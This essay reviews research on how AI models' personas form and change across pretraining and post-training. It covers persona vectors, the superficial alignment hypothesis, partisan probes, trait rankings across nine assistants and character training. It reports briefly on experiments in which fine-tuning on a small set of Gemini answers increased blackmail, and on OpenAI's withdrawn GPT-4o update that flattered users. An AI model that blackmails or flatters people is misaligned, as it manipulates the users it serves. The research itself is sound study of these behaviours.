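Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for the directions of four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. Early checkpoints can't follow instructions, so the researchers had the model continue a text about what a character called Alex would do on finding a neighbour's wallet. The text described Alex as cruel in one version and harmless in the other. The difference between the two versions' average activations gave the trait's direction.

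Usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, about as early as the first stereotypes in OLMo 2. They may have existed earlier, because the method can only find them once a model can write coherent text. The humour direction appeared much later and had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

Early directions still worked on the finished assistant, although the earliest had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated directions score near 0. An early direction contains part of the later one, which is enough to have an effect, but the researchers' conclusion that "the same direction persists across all alignment stages" is somewhat too strong. The effects can be modest. In one test on a base model, steering raised the average evil score from 1.5 to about 13 out of 100. In a second model, Apertus 8B, most results were similar,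 but evil directions from most of pretraining had almost no effect on the assistant version.

The study also compared the stages of post-training and found that SFT reduced the effect of steering only for impoliteness, while the effect for evil and sycophancy fell at the DPO stage. The drop for sycophancy may be compatible with the finding that OLMo 3's sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how much steering adds to a model's normal level of a trait. If DPO makes a model more sycophantic to begin with, steering has less left to add.

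### The best case for the surface account

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, so alignment only has to teach it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users", and a few examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no preference training. People judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and those of text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, in 65%. Only 13 of the examples dealt with harmful requests, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts.

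Training a good assistant takes little post-training data, but even a small amount can change a model a lot. In Google DeepMind's experiments, training on Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts increased blackmail. Under the persona account, a few examples should be enough, because they only have to select a character the model has already learned.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence. The researchers had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 prompts. At each token, they gave the base model the text so far and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", while the facts in the answers usually came from tokens that both models ranked first. Two other pairs of models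 gave similar results.

However, the base model's input at every step included the chat model's preceding words, which made agreement much more likely. After "There are strong arguments on both sides. Supporters", almost any model will go on to describe the supporters. If the two models agreed on each token independently 77.7% of the time, a base model generating text on its own would match the chat model's first 20 tokens less than 1% of the time.

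Fine-tuning can change a questionnaire result even if it changes few tokens, because an answer is often a single letter. *Nudging* (2024) found that base and aligned models disagree most where the base model is uncertain. More than 80% of the large disagreements fell on the 11% of tokens where the base model's first choice had a probability below one half. Some of these must be choices between equivalent phrasings, but a base model would also be uncertain about an opinion that varies from writer to writer.

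Lin and colleagues used a prompt containing instructions and three example answers to make base models behave like assistants without further training. In their tests, strong base models prompted this way matched or beat the aligned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B. This is good evidence that a passable assistant already exists in the base model, which again fits the persona account equally well.

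The main objection to the superficial alignment hypothesis was that post-training teaches more than style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reported that training on 1,000 maths examples improved a model's maths far more than training on 1,000 general examples like those of Zhou and colleagues. Both positions were defensible, partly because nobody had defined "superficial".

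Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a definition based on task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. The program can use the pretrained model without counting it toward this length, which includes only what someone has to add, such as a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

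On school maths problems, a program of about 545 bytes (4,358 bits) brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, while none of the three pretrained models in the study scored above 29.6% unaided. After pretraining, the smaller Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score. After post-training, anything beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. This suggests that pretraining already makes a high score possible, and that post-training shortens the program needed to reach it. Olmo 3's post-training included the training problems for this test, which may explain part of the drop in program length. The researchers don't say how short a program must be to count as superficial, and they can only give upper limits, since someone may always find a shorter one.

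These tests covered maths, translation and following instructions, not values or personality. The length of a change's description is also a poor measure of how much a character has changed. The instruction "answer every question as a cruel person would" takes up only 45 bytes, but its effect would be more than superficial. The surface account is therefore strongest for knowledge and skills. For values, the evidence shows only that the change can be described briefly.

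### A partisan direction before and after alignment

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, applies the surface account to politics. Tam had earlier trained a linear probe on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, using activations from the aligned Llama 3.1 8B. Republican tweets score high along the probe's direction and Democratic tweets score low. In the new study, Tam gave both the base and aligned models 84 prompts, such as "Abortion access in America should be..." and "The best way to cook a steak is...", and scored their activations along the same direction.

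| | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Lowest to highest | −0.5 to 1.253 | −0.011 to 0.388 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

The base model took sides in its text, though not always the same side. It wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would "be a disaster". The aligned model gave balanced summaries. Tam concludes that alignment leaves the partisan structure in place but disconnects it from what the model writes.

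The base scores are hard to interpret because the probe was trained on the aligned model. Tam points out that they may not measure partisanship in the base model at all, and finding out would require a separate probe. One prompt, about the conservative Heritage Foundation, produced the maximum score of 1.253 and widens the base range. Without it, the base model's standard deviation would still be about 0.20, nearly three times the aligned model's.

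The prompt format might explain more. The aligned model usually starts a new answer instead of continuing the sentence, which suggests that it received the prompts in its chat template. In that case, if Tam took the scores from the last token, that token would have been the same template marker every time for the aligned model but a word that varied by prompt for the base model. This alone would bring the aligned scores closer together. Running both models on plain text would show whether the format is responsible.

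The aligned model's average score falls on the Republican side, although its answers were neutral. Tam broke the score down with a sparse autoencoder and found that about two thirds of it was a constant that reflected the average tweet in the training data. The feature that contributed most was one for formal, numbered lists, which Republicans had apparently tweeted more often, so the direction labeled "partisan" was partly measuring format.

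Tam's steering experiments give some support to the idea of a disconnection. Steering along features for partisan policy content made the base model's text more partisan but left the aligned model's text balanced. In Tam's earlier work, however, steering along the full direction did make the aligned model produce partisan text, so alignment seems to have weakened the connection without cutting it. These results all come from one 8-billion-parameter model.

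Tam also suggests that forced-choice tests may have produced the left-wing lean in other studies. That can't be the whole explanation, because the newer assistants that Aldahoul and colleagues tested also gave more liberal replies than conservative ones to real users' questions.

### Retained knowledge and hidden preferences

A model needs to represent partisanship to summarize a party conference, recognize whose slogan it is reading or write both sides of a debate. A partisan direction that survives alignment shows that the model can still represent partisanship, but not that it holds political views hidden by its polite answers. The persona and surface accounts both predict that such a direction will survive. Its survival counts only against a version of the narrowing account in which training erases the other characters.

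Steering doesn't show that a model normally uses a direction, because adding the direction can create an effect that was absent before. Removing the direction is more informative. Suppose an aligned model has to choose between two equally good grant applications, one from a left-wing group and one from a right-wing group. If it usually picks the left-wing group, but picks evenly once researchers remove the partisan direction, then the direction was influencing a decision that didn't call for it, which would be evidence of a hidden preference. The activation patching on stereotypes was closer to this test because it examined a preference the models already showed, but that preference was between sentences, not people.

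The coin-flip experiment comes closest so far to showing a preference when the assistant wasn't speaking. But the base model didn't share that preference, so post-training introduced it, rather than alignment failing to remove it after pretraining.

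## Similarity between assistants and the range of characters they can play

Between-model spread is how much assistants differ from one another, persona range is how widely one assistant can vary the characters it plays, and we learn little about one by testing the other. For example, two companies' assistants might answer everyday questions in almost the same voice, yet each might still play a convincing pirate if asked.

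### Nine assistants choose between traits

*Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) compared nine assistants from nine developers, all current in early 2026, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers used a system prompt rather than a questionnaire. It told the model to adopt one of two traits, such as "structured" or "poetic", without saying which. The model then answered a user's request, and a judge model, GLM 4.5 Air, inferred from the answer which trait the first model had picked. Each model did this 10,256 times with pairs from a list of 144 traits, so each trait came up about 142 times per model.

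The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. In its usual form, the ratings predict each contest, and the surprise in the result determines how far they move:

expected chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

new rating of A = old rating + K × (result − expected chance)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much each result can change a rating. If "structured" is rated 1200 and "poetic" 1000, "structured" should win 76% of the time, so a loss lowers its rating about three times as much as a win raises it.

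Each model's ranking of the 144 traits was compared with every other model's using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlations ranged from 0.636 (Qwen3 and Trinity-Mini) to 0.906 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1), with an average of 0.763 over all 36 pairs. Traits like "systematic", "methodical" and "analytical" ranked high, and "foolish" and "sycophantic" were in the bottom 15 for every model.

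The method probably adds to this high agreement. The judge has to name one of the two traits even if the model ignored the instruction and answered as usual. A typical chatbot answer, with its headings and bullet points, looks more structured than mystical, so the ranking may partly reflect how chatbots format text. The same judge scored all nine models, so any quirk in its judgements would raise every correlation.

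The test also shows models the names of the traits. Krishna and colleagues chose it partly so they wouldn't have to ask models about themselves, but a model can avoid the word "sycophantic" because it sounds bad and still flatter its users.

### What a ranking does by itself

Krishna and colleagues found that the models agreed most about the traits at the top and bottom of the list and least about those in the middle, such as "poetic" and "playful". They suggest that a model's personality forms in this middle range.

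But ranks near the ends of a list have less room to differ. Suppose the nine models share one underlying set of preferences, and each departs from it at random, by equally large amounts for every trait. If the scores are normally distributed and the average correlation is 0.76, a rough calculation gives the right-hand column:

| Average position of the trait | Reported spread of ranks (standard deviation) | Expected from equal disagreement |
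|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 9.2 | about 12 |
| 21–50 | 18.5 | about 20 |
| 51–100 | 22.5 | about 23 |
| 101–144 | 15.7 | about 16 |

Nearly the whole pattern would appear even if the models disagreed equally about every trait. Only the top 20 traits show noticeably more agreement than this would produce. The researchers also cite the larger spread at the bottom than at the top as evidence that alignment amplifies traits better than it suppresses them. However, their bottom group has 44 traits and reaches further into the middle of the list, which is enough to produce the difference.

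Their comparison of "creative" models has a similar problem. Creative traits had ratings closest to the neutral 1000 in the models from xAI, Alibaba and Mistral. GPT-5.1's average for these traits was 757, which on the usual scale means winning about 20% of contests against an average trait. But a model that picked traits at random would score 1000 on all of them and count as the most creative in the study. Models with higher creative scores also tended to have ratings bunched around the middle (a correlation of 0.87), which weak or inconsistent choices would also produce.

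The study included no base models, so it shows that assistants are alike but not why. The researchers name similar pretraining text, overlapping pools of annotators and similar safety rules as plausible causes. The best before-and-after evidence that models become more alike after fine-tuning is still the political survey in which aligned models scored closer together than their base versions, but that comparison covered only three models.

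### The same metaphor from different models

Jiang and colleagues compared models by the text of their answers rather than by trait labels. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, collected 50 answers per model to each request, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is identical. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two models also wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, but both were Qwen models, so this match isn't evidence that models from different companies are alike.

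Schaeffer and colleagues worked out how similar two answers to the same prompt should be when they express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. Such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. The least similar models in the original study scored about the same, so only the upper part of the range suggests that the models' answers expressed the same idea. The excess similarity that remained under this stricter comparison came from pairs of answers by the same model, so it reflects how much one model's answers vary when a prompt is repeated rather than how much models differ from each other.

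Another of the original measurements did compare models. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about 8. The count would be 1 if every model had its own distinct style, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the answers gave no clue to which model wrote them. The measured average is somewhat closer to the count expected from distinct styles.

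Nobody has shown that people would do better. About 90% of the answers in the original data that Schaeffer and colleagues examined compared time to a river, but that metaphor is at least as old as Heraclitus. They abandoned a pilot to collect human answers for comparison because they suspected that most participants had used a language model.

Jiang and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but their list of possibilities includes pretraining data, alignment and contamination with other models' text. The wording of the prompt also matters. In tests on 15 newer models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the most common idea made up 48% of the metaphors they could classify. The most effective rewordings, one of which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, reduced this to about 35%.

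### Training a character on purpose

Developers also choose their assistants' personalities. According to an interview that Lambert quotes, Anthropic's Amanda Askell wrote descriptions of traits, then had the model invent requests that would bring out a trait, answer them, and rank its own answers by how well they showed the trait. This process used no human ratings. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Lambert points out that outsiders don't know how much effort a company puts into making a model follow its document.

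Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built a public version of the method, which is also where the trait contests come from. They used small aligned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and trained each one on 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a malicious one:

1. The researchers wrote a constitution of about ten statements in the first person. One for the humorous character begins "I am not afraid to gently tease".
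2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with the constitution in view, and the small model answered them without it. DPO then trained the small model to prefer the larger model's answers.
3. The small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and then trained on these by SFT.

Before this training, the three models ranked the traits differently, with an average correlation of 0.44. Llama was more colloquial, Qwen more formal, and Gemma more excitable and even anxious. After training on the loving constitution, the correlation rose to 0.87. Two developers who write similar constitutions could therefore end up with similar assistants, even if they start from different base models.

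The rise probably exaggerates how much their characters converged. The models' preferences were much weaker before training, and weak preferences give noisy rankings, which would differ even between models with the same preferences. All three models also learned from the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, which served as the judge too. Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini showed that a model can pick up traits from whichever model wrote its training answers, so some of the shared character may come from the teacher rather than the constitution.

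The same method also makes models differ. The loving constitution made Llama gentler and more contemplative, while one about the flourishing of humanity made it more concerned with ethics and less sycophantic. The malicious constitution reversed many of the changes that these two had in common. Character training gives a developer more control over the assistant persona, and whether assistants become more alike depends on what the developers ask for. (Even identical requests may leave some differences, since reward models built on Llama and Gemma kept different preferences after training on the same data.)

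### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1

OpenAI's models show how much one company's assistant can change. Krishna and colleagues ran the trait contests on GPT-4o as well as GPT-5.1. They think it highly likely that both came from the same base model, in which case the differences between them come from later training. These are some of the traits that moved, with 1 as the most preferred:

| Trait | Rank in GPT-4o | Rank in GPT-5.1 |
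|---|---|---|
| Structured | 9 | 1 |
| Patient | 79 | 17 |
| Poetic | 29 | 124 |
| Mystical | 111 | 136 |

"Conservative" also rose by 61 places, while "idealistic" fell by 62 and "enthusiastic" by 47. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.831, lower than the 0.906 between GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so on this test GPT-5.1 was more similar to a competitor's model than to its own predecessor.

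In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

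OpenAI later reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. But when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained that it was colder and more mechanical.

In this case, user feedback pushed the model towards flattery, and the company then decided it didn't want the result. Because the developer chose which preferences to count, the case doesn't fit well with the idea that preference training gives every model the character people like best. The trait contests don't measure the withdrawn update itself, and we can't tell from them which part of the later training made GPT-5.1 less poetic. That change could be a side effect of making the model less flattering, or of training it harder on mathematics and code.

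All these comparisons describe assistants' default behavior. GPT-5.1 might rank "poetic" 124th and still write good poetry when told to be a poet.

### Describing a person to the model

Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript in Psych-201, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire answers. These details hardly helped models predict people's choices. The effect ranged from d = −0.02 to d = 0.02 and was equally small for base and instruction-tuned models. It stayed small in experiments on development, where age is known to matter.

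This result is evidence against using such descriptions to simulate individuals, but it reveals little about persona range. A model might change its answers a great deal for a 70-year-old and still predict this particular 70-year-old no better. The transcripts also contain the person's earlier choices, which probably predict the next choice better than a date of birth does. The base models gained nothing either, so the result gives no sign that post-training removed an ability.

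A more direct test comes from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (not the team behind *LIMA*). They gave a model the same two-option question twice, with one detail of the persona changed, and measured the difference:

persona effect = log-odds of option A for one persona − log-odds of option A for the other

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. If a cautious character picks a risky option 50% of the time and a bold one 62%, the effect is about 0.49. The researchers measured 57 attributes, from age to risk tolerance, in seven pairs of base and trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

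Training multiplied the average size of these effects by 0.76 to 4.96, depending on the model. With the largest multiplier, the bold character in the example would pick the risky option about 92% of the time instead of 62%. On this measure, persona range can grow a lot after post-training, contrary to what the narrowing account predicts for characters.

In OLMo 3, SFT strengthened the attribute's effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but it weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. Preference fine-tuning with DPO mostly kept the relative importance of the attributes as SFT had left it. In the three model families where the researchers could separate the two stages, multiplying every effect by the same number described the change during DPO much better than the change during SFT.

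### Stronger characters are not more accurate ones

A larger persona effect could just reflect a cruder stereotype. Zhou and colleagues therefore used real answers to American surveys to check whether each model correctly predicted the direction of the difference between two groups. Guessing would be right half the time, and the answers of one half of the human respondents predicted the direction in the other half 95% of the time. Base models were right 54% to 70% of the time. Post-training clearly changed accuracy in only one of seven model families, Llama 3.1, where it improved.

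Post-training made the models worse at matching how answers were spread within each group. In all eight comparisons, the post-trained version responded more strongly to the persona, but in six of them it fit the surveys worse, mostly because it was overconfident. When Zhou and colleagues flattened each model's probabilities by a single amount, fitted to human data, the loss of fit from choosing the more responsive version almost disappeared. Flattening can't change which group a model gives a higher probability of saying yes, so errors in the direction of group differences remained.

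We would expect these results if training leaves a model able to play the same characters but makes its answers as each one overconfident. However, the results come from small models and forced-choice questions. A model that picks the right multiple-choice answer for a devout rural voter may still write that voter's opinions in a consultant's style.

Assistants also tend to drift out of character in long conversations. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) assigned seven aligned models eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, and ran conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models' Big Five scores moved away from the characters' scores and towards the ones the same models had with no role. This happened more when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe, than when they interviewed the character about itself.

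An assistant may show a wider range of characters at the start of a conversation than it can keep up. The default character pulls the assistant back toward itself, at least during practical tasks, which fits the finding that models sit near the assistant end of the Assistant Axis when they help with code or writing. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested no base models, though, and a base model might stop playing Lestat even sooner.

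Characters from training persist better than characters from a prompt. When Maiya and colleagues told their models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves, models with only a system prompt often reverted to a generic helpful assistant, while character-trained models more often kept their trained manner.

### Losing the spread of answers and getting it back

The studies that find a loss mostly measure something other than the range of characters a model can play. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) reported an increased distance from human answers, but that result concerns how much a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated. They left steering, which is closer to the range of characters, for further evaluation. Besides these two kinds of pluralism, they describe a third, in which one reply sets out all the reasonable positions. A cautious assistant might do that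 very well while failing at the other two.

Before that paper, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues had studied the problem in *Understanding the effects of RLHF on LLM generalisation and diversity* (2023). Several later studies linked alignment to a loss of variety in what models write. This work mainly examined repeated answers from one model, and its results don't show that assistants from different companies had become alike.

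Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tested both kinds of loss in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. For the spread of answers, they used seven datasets, including a 120-item personality inventory. The instruction-tuned model was further from the target than its base model in 20 of 21 comparisons. (The paper says all of them, but its own results show Llama improving on a task about drawing from an urn.)

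To test steering, researchers showed a model several of one person's answers and had it predict the next. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, accuracy rose more often than it fell, so the models hadn't simply become worse at learning from examples.

The size of the steering loss depends heavily on the measure. These are the results for individual respondents to the World Values Survey, with the same kind of penalty that Binz and colleagues used:

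| Model | Accuracy, base / aligned | Prediction penalty, base / aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% / 40.4% | 1.50 / 4.10 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% / 40.6% | 1.74 / 4.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% / 39.4% | 1.57 / 1.76 |

The aligned models picked the right answer almost as often as before alignment, but they were far too certain when they were wrong, so the penalty more than doubled in two of the three models. Flattening their probabilities might remove much of this increase too.

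Sorensen and colleagues then developed a training method to restore the variety. Each training example describes a task and then lists, in random order, several answers from the same source, such as one person's survey replies or a set of random draws. The model trains only on the answers. It must predict the first answer from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over all plausible answers in realistic proportions. With each further answer, it can narrow its predictions to that particular person or source.

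This is a form of supervised fine-tuning, like Centaur's training on human choices, so fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's answers. On the seven datasets, the new models matched human and other target distributions better than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10, and worse in one. They were less useful as assistants, because their general abilities were closer to a base model's and they often failed to follow instructions such as "in five words".

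The researchers normally started from base models, but they also tried the method on the instruction-tuned versions. The average distance of the instruction-tuned models from the target distributions fell from 0.228 to 0.069. Base models reached the same distance after this training, down from 0.083. The training used only about 39,000 examples, a tiny amount compared with pretraining, and the test datasets came from separate sources. The instruction-tuned models probably still had most of what they needed to know about how people differ, and instruction tuning had changed how they used it, though they may have learned to spread their answers from scratch.
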